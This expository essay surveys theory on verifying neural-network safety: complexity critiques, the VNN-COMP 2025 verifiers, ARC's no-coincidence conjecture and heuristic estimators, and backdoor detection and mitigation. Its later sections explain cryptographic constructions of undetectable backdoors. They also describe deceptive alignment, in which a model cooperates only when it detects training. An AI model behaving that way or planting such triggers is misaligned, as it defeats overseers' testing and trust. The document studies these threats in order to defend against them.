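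Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. One of the five main arguments concerns complexity. Yao converts a formula with m variables into a policy that reads m bits and acts unsafely whenever they make the formula false. Deciding whether such a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, and the proof is sound. Yao then extends it to systems that may fail occasionally, but a single bad input out of 2^m gives an error rate of 2^(−m), so the proof covers only tolerances below that.

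Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹ and wrongly claims that this falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The proof covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can test all 537 million inputs of that length. For longer inputs, about 4.6 billion random tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the error rate on the tested distribution is below 10⁻⁹. Running that many tests is demanding, but the difficulty does not come from coNP-completeness.

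Yao answers critics of worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system searches for edge cases, so a low average error rate is little reassurance. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but not to expect that a given network will be hard to verify. The hardness theorem is about the worst case over networks, and searching for bad inputs to a network does not turn it into one of the hard ones. Choosing the network's weights might, as a later section explains. Yao describes a policy with a cryptographic trap, but about half of all inputs trigger it, so ten random tests would all miss it less than one time in a thousand.

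The geometric argument is wrong because it assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can push any safe network over the limit. From this, Yao concludes that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that random weights have no chance of giving one. The φ′ network is a counterexample. Its output stays at or below 0.5 when the forbidden output is 1.5, and changing every weight and bias by up to 0.01 cannot close that gap. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below one per cent, which is evidence against the claim that the result extends to non-zero tolerances.

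The other arguments rest on premises about the world. Yao is right that learning from a one-in-a-million disaster takes on the order of a million independent observations, but developers can also simulate disasters or write a rule by hand. The information argument depends on the premise that real-world safety rules are too numerous and arbitrary for any feasible network to store, but it includes no measurement of the rules or the storage. The last argument depends on the premise that training for capability generally works against safety. Either premise might be true, but it needs evidence from outside the proof.

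### What verifiers could handle in 2025

Verification tools do much better on many actual networks than the worst case suggests. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest with 25 sets of problems, among them these:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
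| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right for given ranges of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label if every value changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | An image keeps its label under small changes |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | A generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
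| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | An image keeps its label when one, some or all pixels change slightly |

These are the sizes of the networks that entrants faced, and no tool may have proved every property of the largest ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branching. It computes guaranteed bounds on the output using linear functions, which give tighter bounds than plain intervals. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, for example into the cases where a particular unit is active and inactive, and tries again on each part. In the worst case the number of parts doubles with every unit, but usually most units need no splitting. Katz and colleagues found that their searches on ACAS Xu never nested anywhere near 300 splits deep.

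Proofs can take much longer for larger input regions. At one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that input changes of up to 0.01 don't alter the network's advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Some of the original ACAS Xu problems took days or never finished. The 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each.

Parameter counts can make the tools look stronger than they are. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. The transformers are a better guide to language models, which share their basic design, but they have only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60 per cent on a simple image test. The properties are also modest, such as keeping the same label for a slightly altered photograph, which is a far simpler requirement than never helping anyone to build a weapon.

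One problem set uses the construction from the NP-hardness proof to test verifiers. It has 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer, much like the example above. The organisers know in advance which formulas are satisfiable, so they can catch tools that give wrong answers. Verifiers, like other software, have bugs, and a false claim of safety is worse than no claim. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

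### Choosing systems that come with proofs

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) propose that developers design systems so that their safety can be proved, rather than deploy arbitrary networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* divides the task into three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

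Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is easy, because a small program can go through it line by line in time roughly proportional to its length. The people relying on the proof don't need to trust whoever found it, which might be a powerful AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest extracting what a network has learned into ordinary code and proving theorems about the code. (A more limited idea, in which a model proves individual answers correct, comes up in a later section.)

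This programme is compatible with both P ≠ NP and NP ≠ coNP. Those conjectures imply that some safe networks are hard to verify or have no short proof, but a designer can avoid such networks. The 2025 competition offers some small-scale evidence that design matters. It included two-level lattice networks, which have their own fast verification algorithms, and classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify. Another entry, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that its behaviour stays the same but its properties become harder to prove, which shows that two networks with the same behaviour can differ a lot in how hard they are to verify.

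The designer must also give up some systems that are safe but lack a manageable proof. Nobody knows whether the remaining systems can be as capable as today's language models. The complexity conjectures don't settle this, because they don't determine whether useful systems have manageable proofs.

A more serious objection is that the proof covers neither the specification nor the world model. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice ACAS Xu gives. Whether that advice prevents collisions also depends on how aircraft move, and they left combining their proofs with a model of that motion to future work. The gap is wider for language. One problem set in the competition concerns a classifier meant to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and the verifier proves that the classifier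 gives the right label throughout a box containing a sentence's known paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which may place a paraphrase that nobody thought of outside the box.

The two impossibility papers are most convincing about specification and coverage, and these arguments do not depend on complexity theory. Yao asks what a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans" would look like, and nobody has written one. Agarwal notes that it is harder to ensure the verified region covers the inputs a system will meet in practice than to do the verification itself. A proof checker cannot detect either problem, because the proof would still be valid.

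Supporters of the programme can start with narrow tasks that have clear specifications, such as keeping a machine's temperature within limits. They can also use a cautious world model that allows for more outcomes than will occur. If the system is safe in all of them, the model does not need to predict which one will happen. But the proof has to cover every extra outcome the model allows, and if these include whatever people might do in response to an AI system, there may be very few useful systems that anyone can prove safe.

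## If a network never misbehaves, is there always a checkable reason?

If NP ≠ coNP, some networks that never give a forbidden output have no short proof of that fact. There might still be a short reason why they never do, one weaker than a proof. Mathematicians often rely on such reasons. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but most mathematicians believe it, because nothing about π suggests a bias. The underlying idea, which Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

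*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) states a restricted version of this idea as a precise conjecture. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment and wants to know whether the behaviour of neural networks always has an explanation.

### A coincidence among random circuits

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate rearranges the possible values of its bits, so the circuit can also run backwards. Neyman's random circuit has 3n wires and n² layers. Each layer has n gates, and each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires. Each gate is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 ways to rearrange the eight possible values of three bits.

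An input to a circuit C is bad if it ends in n zeros and C's output on it also ends in n zeros. The property P(C) holds if C has no bad input.

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these is bad with probability 2^(−n), so we expect about 2ⁿ bad inputs. The probability that there are none is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

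For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 relevant inputs, each bad with probability 1/1,024. We expect 1,024 bad inputs, and the probability of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

This calculation treats the circuit as truly random, which is only an approximation. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has no bad inputs, and for large n the chance of drawing a circuit like that is much greater than e^(−2ⁿ). But P(C) is still rare. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, proved that a random reversible circuit's outputs are nearly independent. If any two outputs are close enough to independent, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of P(C) to about 2^(−n), which is below 0.1 per cent for n = 10.

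Some coincidences happen for no reason, simply because they have so many chances to occur. As Jacob Hilton of ARC explains, if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, we should expect about ten occurrences among the 1,024 possibilities. For n = 10, Neyman's distribution contains about 10^6,400 circuits, so a huge number of them should satisfy P by luck, even though each has only about a 10^(−445) chance. For n = 20, there are about 10^56,000 circuits, each with about a 10^(−455,000) chance, so we should expect none to satisfy P by luck. If a circuit of that size has no bad inputs, something about its structure is probably the reason. Luck becomes plausible again only for circuits with nearly 2ⁿ gates, and for those, trying every input takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

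### A verifier that is allowed to be wrong

The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that such structure always has a short description that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- if C has no bad inputs, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits C, no π makes V accept.

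ARC first tried a simpler conjecture about ordinary circuits that output a single bit, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. This turned out to be too easy, because V could run the circuit on seven random inputs and accept if it got seven 1s, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time for a random function. That V needs no advice and gives no reason why the output is always 1. Many ordinary random circuits also give the same output on every input, so the coincidence wasn't surprising. Sampling doesn't work for the reversible version, because only about one relevant input in 2ⁿ is bad. For n = 100, finding one would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

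If V had to reject every circuit with a bad input, π would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see why, take a nine-bit circuit built from φ or φ′, the formulas from earlier sections. It reads the first three bits as values for x, y and z, ignores the next three, and flips the last three if the formula is false for those values. Running the circuit twice restores the input, so it is reversible. An input ending in 000 keeps that ending exactly when x, y and z satisfy the formula, so the circuit for φ has bad inputs and the circuit for the unsatisfiable φ′ has none. The same construction works for any formula, so if V made no mistakes, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

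So if NP ≠ coNP, V has to accept some circuits that have bad inputs. Neyman describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with probability 2^(−n) of being bad, so we expect one bad case, and the chance of none is about 37 per cent. V has to accept every circuit of this type that has no bad inputs, but the only advice available may be that the first n bits never change. That advice would presumably also make V accept the other 63 per cent, which have bad inputs.

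Acceptance therefore means that C has some structure that makes the absence of bad inputs unsurprising. On its own, acceptance is weak evidence that C has no bad inputs, since V may accept one random circuit in 100 while far fewer satisfy P. A forum post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. However, the error rate can't fall below one divided by the number of circuits unless NP equals coNP, because V would then make no mistakes.

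### The version for neural networks

Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes a version for neural networks and credits it to Paul Christiano of ARC. The network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and an all-negative output stands for a catastrophe. Christiano's conjecture is that a network that never gives such an output always has a short piece of evidence that distinguishes it, with about 99 per cent confidence, from a network with random weights. The two versions have the same structure:

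| | Reversible circuit | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant inputs | 2^(2n) strings that end in n zeros | All 2^(2n) strings of 2n bits |
| Bad output | The last n bits are all 0 | All n numbers are negative |
| Chance that a given input is bad | 2^(−n) | 2^(−n) |
| Expected number of bad inputs | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| Chance of none | about e^(−2ⁿ) | about e^(−2ⁿ) |

The right-hand column holds only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) found that for wide networks with random weights, this depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. If that function averages to zero over a bell curve and isn't a straight line through the origin, the correlation between the outputs on two different inputs shrinks towards zero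 as the network gets deeper.

ReLU does not average to zero, because it is never negative. Two inputs that are uncorrelated at one layer have a correlation of about 0.32 at the next, then 0.49, then 0.60, and eventually close to 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore produces similar outputs for all inputs, and if it avoids an all-negative output on one input, it will probably avoid it on most others. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes its average zero, and each layer then reduces a small correlation by about 27 per cent.

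The independence is weaker for neural networks than for reversible circuits. Using an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, Dunbar and Aaronson show that the dependence is polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. Networks may have to be exponentially wide to match that. Dunbar and Aaronson's formal conjecture also uses inputs of n bits, so a network is expected to have only one bad input and has about a 37 per cent chance of having none. Because chance can easily explain a network with no bad inputs, the version with 2n bits is better.

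### Reasons for belief and doubt

ARC believes the conjecture mainly for the reason Gowers gives, that extremely unlikely facts in mathematics tend to have explanations. One example Neyman mentions is Chebyshev's bias, in which primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this apparent coincidence, although the only known proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. In a later discussion, Neyman reports that ARC generated some small circuits that satisfy P, and that the reason they satisfy it was obvious from looking at them. This is weak evidence, because a larger circuit has more room for obscure structure.

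Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that a network with the unlikely property may, by default, have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about their version. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the principle to hold for many roughly compressible systems but not in general, though the attempted refutations there concern earlier formulations.

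Deliberate obfuscation does not refute the conjecture by itself. Suppose someone takes a circuit that obviously satisfies P and rewrites it until nobody can see why the result, C, satisfies P. The original circuit, the reason it satisfies P, and the random choices made during the rewriting still form a short explanation, because V can repeat the rewriting and check that it produces C. Finding this explanation might be infeasible, but the conjecture requires only that it exists. For a counterexample, Aaronson would need circuits that satisfy P but have no such explanation.

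It is hard to exhibit a circuit that satisfies P for no checkable reason, because any short proof that it satisfies P can serve as the advice for the verifier V. Neyman points out that a refutation could avoid this problem by showing that every V fails to accept some circuit that satisfies P, without identifying the circuit.

Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every lucky circuit, however improbable. Researchers might still find a particular V that very likely works. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture.

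### Estimates in place of certificates

ARC calls the explanations it is looking for heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument assumes that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't, and it can be revised when someone points out such a reason. For example, in the circuit (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∧ x₃) with random inputs, each bracket is true with probability ¼, so a first estimate for the whole circuit is 1/16. But x₂ appears in both brackets, and accounting for this gives the correct probability, ⅛.

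For a language model, the explanation might be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to have an algorithm read it and estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how an explanation could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each event separately, with about three million tests in total.

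ARC's research now centres on the matching sampling principle. It states that for every network architecture there is an estimator G such that, for any weights, some explanation π at most about as long as the weights lets G estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. If there is time to run the network 1/ε² times, sampling has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so G's must be no larger. To stop π from simply stating the answer, the principle requires G to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network with the same π.

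G must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G's estimate may never rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, until an explanation connected the tested inputs to the rest. Refusing to generalize from the tested inputs looks perverse for an ordinary function but makes more sense for a model that may behave well only when it is being tested.

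The principle does not require G to check that π is true. ARC considers a training process that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. Nothing in the structure of the weights explains the high average. An algorithm that monitored the search can report that it took place, but G would have to accept this advice without checking it. According to ARC, making such advice verifiable could multiply G's running time by the number of parameters.

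For practical use, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a second algorithm to build π during training, in about the same time as the training itself. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that finished weights could be obfuscated, which is another reason to watch the training. ARC's current approach therefore relies more on someone having recorded the reason honestly as it arose than on the reason being checkable.

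### An estimator for random networks

The most developed result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a given network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any input. They measure accuracy by averaging the squared error over networks with random weights, so their guarantee covers typical random networks but allows large errors on unusual ones.

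The method tracks cumulants, which are statistics such as means, variances and covariances, together with higher-order quantities that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve:

1. Start with the input, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each layer of weights, calculate how the weights change the cumulants.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial approximation and use it to estimate the new cumulants.
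4. Repeat until the last layer and read off the estimated mean.

Tracking higher-order cumulants takes longer but gives better estimates in wide networks. For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs only n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

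Rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a final unit exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, their error was below 30 per cent of the true value. Drawing that many samples would usually produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

### From random networks to trained ones

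The cumulant method works because the high-order cumulants it ignores are usually small when weights are random, but training can make them large. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights. They leave trained, very deep and narrow networks as open problems. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the second layer of weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* offers trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as test cases, and even these are "uninterpreted".

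*A Mike's-Eye View*, a personal account by one ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be a serious warning sign.

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not guarantee that V is reliable on trained networks. In the neural version, every network without bad inputs has an explanation, including trained networks, but the limit on V's mistakes applies only to random networks. Trained networks are very different from random ones, so V might accept most trained networks that do have bad inputs. A proof might also give no way to find the explanations.

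Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. A refutation would not justify so strong a conclusion. The conjecture is false if every V misses some circuits, but those circuits could be extremely rare or of a kind that training never produces. To learn whether trained networks are inscrutable, researchers would also need to know which circuits training tends to produce. Neyman says that a refutation might still cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

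## Can a hidden trigger in a trained model be found or neutralised?

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger and behave normally on almost everything else. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector is right 90 per cent of the time, but any tax return can be made to pass with some small change, perhaps in how the address is written. Only the company can work out the change, and it sells that information to tax evaders. A held-out test won't reveal the problem, because honest taxpayers almost never make that exact change.

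Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient tester with black-box access will detect the backdoor (recounted in Alam and Saalmann's 2026 MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML*). In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under similar assumptions that some language models have no efficient filter for harmful prompts, and that filtering harmful outputs is intractable in some settings.

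In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender more information, namely the full description of the model and a particular input that may contain the trigger.

### The defendability game

Both players know a class F of functions that label n-bit inputs with 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game goes as follows:

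1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger x*. The defender can also draw more inputs from D, and must then accept or reject.

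The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, and also wins if the attacker's f* breaks the rules. A defender who guesses wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before learning x*. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* first, they could choose f to output 1 at x* and f* to output 1 at some other random input, which would remove a backdoor instead of planting one. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method could tell the cases apart.

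### Rare triggers are easier to catch

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class F is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, threshold functions, which output 1 when a number is large enough, have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but no threshold function labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

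Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is the larger of ½ and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. A rarer trigger is easier to catch because a function that matches f nearly everywhere but differs at a randomly chosen point must be unusual within its class.

The defence uses learning to test for this strangeness. Suppose d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The defender draws 200,000 inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a classical learning method to predict the label of the suspect input. If the function is f*, the sample has at least an 80 per cent chance of containing no altered inputs. The learner then trains only on labels that f would give, and will very probably predict f(x*), which differs from f*(x*). With 2,000 repetitions and a majority vote, the defender loses less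 than 0.02 per cent of games.

The attacker can win half the time once ε reaches 1/d. Suppose F shatters ten inputs, D is uniform over them, and the attacker picks f by labelling them at random. Flipping the label at x* gives another random labelling, so f* has the same distribution as f.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but if F is efficiently PAC-learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner instead. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable without assuming any conjecture, meaning a polynomial-time method reaches any confidence 1 − δ as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

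Circuits in general are a different matter. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no polynomial-time defender of polynomial-size circuits can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even if f* differs from f on a single input. The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at x*. A punctured key still computes the function everywhere else, but to anyone who has only that key, the value at x* looks like a coin flip. One-way functions are enough to build such keys. The proof compares three circuits, each of them obfuscated:

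- f, which computes the pseudorandom function with the full key;
- an intermediate circuit, which uses the punctured key and has the correct value at x* written in;
- f*, which is the same except that the value written in at x* is wrong.

The first two circuits behave identically, so iO makes them indistinguishable. The last two differ in one hardcoded bit, and telling which bit is correct would require predicting the pseudorandom function's value at x* from the punctured key. Therefore, no efficient defender can tell f from f*.

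The defender here lacks only computing time. Circuits that take a million bits to describe have a VC dimension d of at most a million. With 128-bit inputs, dε is then below 10⁻³², so the voting method would almost never fail if the defender could run it.

### A defence that reads the mechanism

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is much faster than learning. It rejects the suspect input if that input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

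Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects whenever the tree makes more than 20 tests. A random input reaches any particular leaf deeper than 20 tests with probability at most 2⁻²¹, so it reaches any such leaf less than once in 2,000 tries. If f and f* both label x* within 20 tests, they also disagree on every input that matches x* on the 40 or fewer bits tested, which is at least one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If ε is smaller than that, at least one of the two trees must reach a deep leaf at x*. That tree is very unlikely to be f, because the attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random. The defender therefore loses less than one game in 2,000, and needs only a single run of the tree and no samples.

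Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how a function computes its answer to the suspect input, without running the function on any others. Extending the idea to Boolean formulas is harder. A natural test is to check whether the suspect input gives any gate a combination of values that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a formula whose trigger this test misses. The formula agrees with x₍ₙ₋₁₎ ∧ xₙ on every input except one, but on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is true on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, so a mechanistic defence may have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it.

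### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the tax office can use its detector in a way that makes any backdoor harmless, it doesn't need to know whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the true label of three bits is x + y + z modulo 2, the rule that φ expresses, and a supplier's model gives the right label everywhere except at (1, 0, 0). To label (1, 0, 0) safely, the user picks three random bits u, queries the model on u and on u + (1, 0, 0), and adds the two answers modulo 2. If both answers are right, the sum is the true label of (1, 0, 0). Each query on its own is uniformly random, so it has a one in eight chance of hitting the bad input, and the sum is wrong at most a quarter of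 the time. A majority vote over 25 tries is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

Alam and Saalmann describe the version for polynomials of degree d over a finite number system. The defender queries the model at d + 1 points on a random line through the suspect input and uses the answers to calculate the polynomial's value at that input. For degree 3, this takes four queries, and the result is right at least two thirds of the time if the model errs on at most one input in 12. Repeating the procedure makes the result more reliable.

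Real-valued data is harder, because shifting a point at random may take it outside the range of normal inputs, where the model could do anything. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by choosing two points on a line through the suspect input so that each, taken alone, is distributed like a normal input. If the true rule is close to linear, they can then correct the model's answer without labelled data, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on the number of input variables, n. Learning the rule from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples.

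The supplied model must be very accurate, because extending a line from two distant points magnifies small errors by a factor of order n. With 1,000 variables, guaranteeing an answer within 0.1 requires the supplied model to be within 0.000005 on most inputs. A refined version, which assumes the noise in the true labels is harmless, reduces this magnification somewhat and also prevents an attacker from pushing the average answer for a chosen person up or down. For polynomials of degree d, the magnification can be of order (nd²)^d.

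Another of their methods returns a complete clean model. It works when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the true rule is close to a weighted sum of parity functions in which no weight is tiny. For example, with true as 1 and false as −1, "x and y" equals ½(x + y + xy − 1), so every weight is ½ or −½. A model that is accurate on average must have nearly the same weights as the true rule, whatever its supplier has hidden in it. The defender queries the supplied model to find which parity functions have large weights, then re-estimates those weights from trusted data. The new model therefore depends on the true rule and the trusted data but hardly at all on the supplier's choices.

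All these guarantees require the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of trusted examples. They also require the true labels to be close to a rule of a known form, which the buyer usually has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no secure method works for every distribution. The guarantees hold even if the attacker chooses the suspect input, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game that input is drawn at random.

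A more general method, randomised smoothing, labels many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the majority label. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 84 per cent of the noisy copies get the same label, the smoothed model gives that label everywhere within a distance of about 0.5. This can defeat a trigger that relies on a tiny change to the input. But a supplier can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input with almost no loss of average accuracy, and then the noisy copies will all get the same wrong label. Self-correction avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over the whole distribution.

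It is unclear whether any of this could work for language models. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. There is no obvious way to tell whether a tax return is fraudulent, or a request dangerous, by combining the answers for two random returns or requests.

### When mitigation is possible but detection is not

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a related threat in which an honest developer trains a model and an attacker then looks for inputs on which it fails. A defence by detection must flag such inputs, while a defence by mitigation may either flag them or answer them correctly. Neither may flag more than a small share of ordinary inputs.

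For classification, a method for detecting inputs that contain a trigger can be converted into a method for mitigating them, and vice versa. A detector can serve as a mitigator if it returns the model's answer along with its flag. Turning a mitigator into a detector means flagging inputs for which its answer differs from the model's, which works only if each input has a single right answer. Two good summaries of an article may have no sentence in common, so for generated text a difference doesn't indicate an error.

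Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation works and detection is impossible. The proof assumes three cryptographic tools: a form of encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. Questions in this task have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or above. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to about level K. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until one of them is a question too hard for it to answer, and the encryption hides that question's difficulty from the defender. The mitigator doesn't need to know the difficulty, because it can use on the order of √K fresh examples (roughly a thousand if K is a million) to answer questions slightly too hard for the model.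 A detector fails even with far more fresh examples.

The task is artificial, but the result shows that a defender can sometimes gain more by working harder on the answer than by trying to recognise hostile inputs. It doesn't help the tax office, because it assumes that whoever trained the model was honest.

### Trained models are not cryptographically obfuscated

The impossibility proof for circuits assumes an attacker who runs an obfuscator, and ordinary training does nothing similar. Christiano and colleagues agree that training is unlikely to produce their construction, so the theorem is poor evidence that a typical trained network is indefensible. It does rule out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, and a malicious supplier could choose an atypical one. But known obfuscation methods are far too slow for a network of useful size, so for now a supplier couldn't carry out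 this particular attack on a large model.

Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, meaning that people struggle to understand how they work. This matters for deceptive alignment, the problem that led them to study backdoors. A deceptively aligned system would cooperate when it detected signs of being in training and stop when those signs were absent, so their absence would act as the trigger.

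In that case, though, the trigger depends on what the model has learned rather than on chance, and it may never occur in the training distribution, so the guarantees based on VC dimension and leaf depth don't apply. Christiano and colleagues are also wary of defences that rely on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of a network that recognises training. So far they have few examples of such defences, and a decision tree is much easier to interpret than a language model.

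Developers can record the whole training process, which gives them an advantage that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit proof, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could compute the correct value at x* and see that f* gives a different one. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was produced. This resembles the Alignment Research Center's plan to build explanations during training. A customer who receives only the finished weights would not benefit.

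### Between learnable and indefensible

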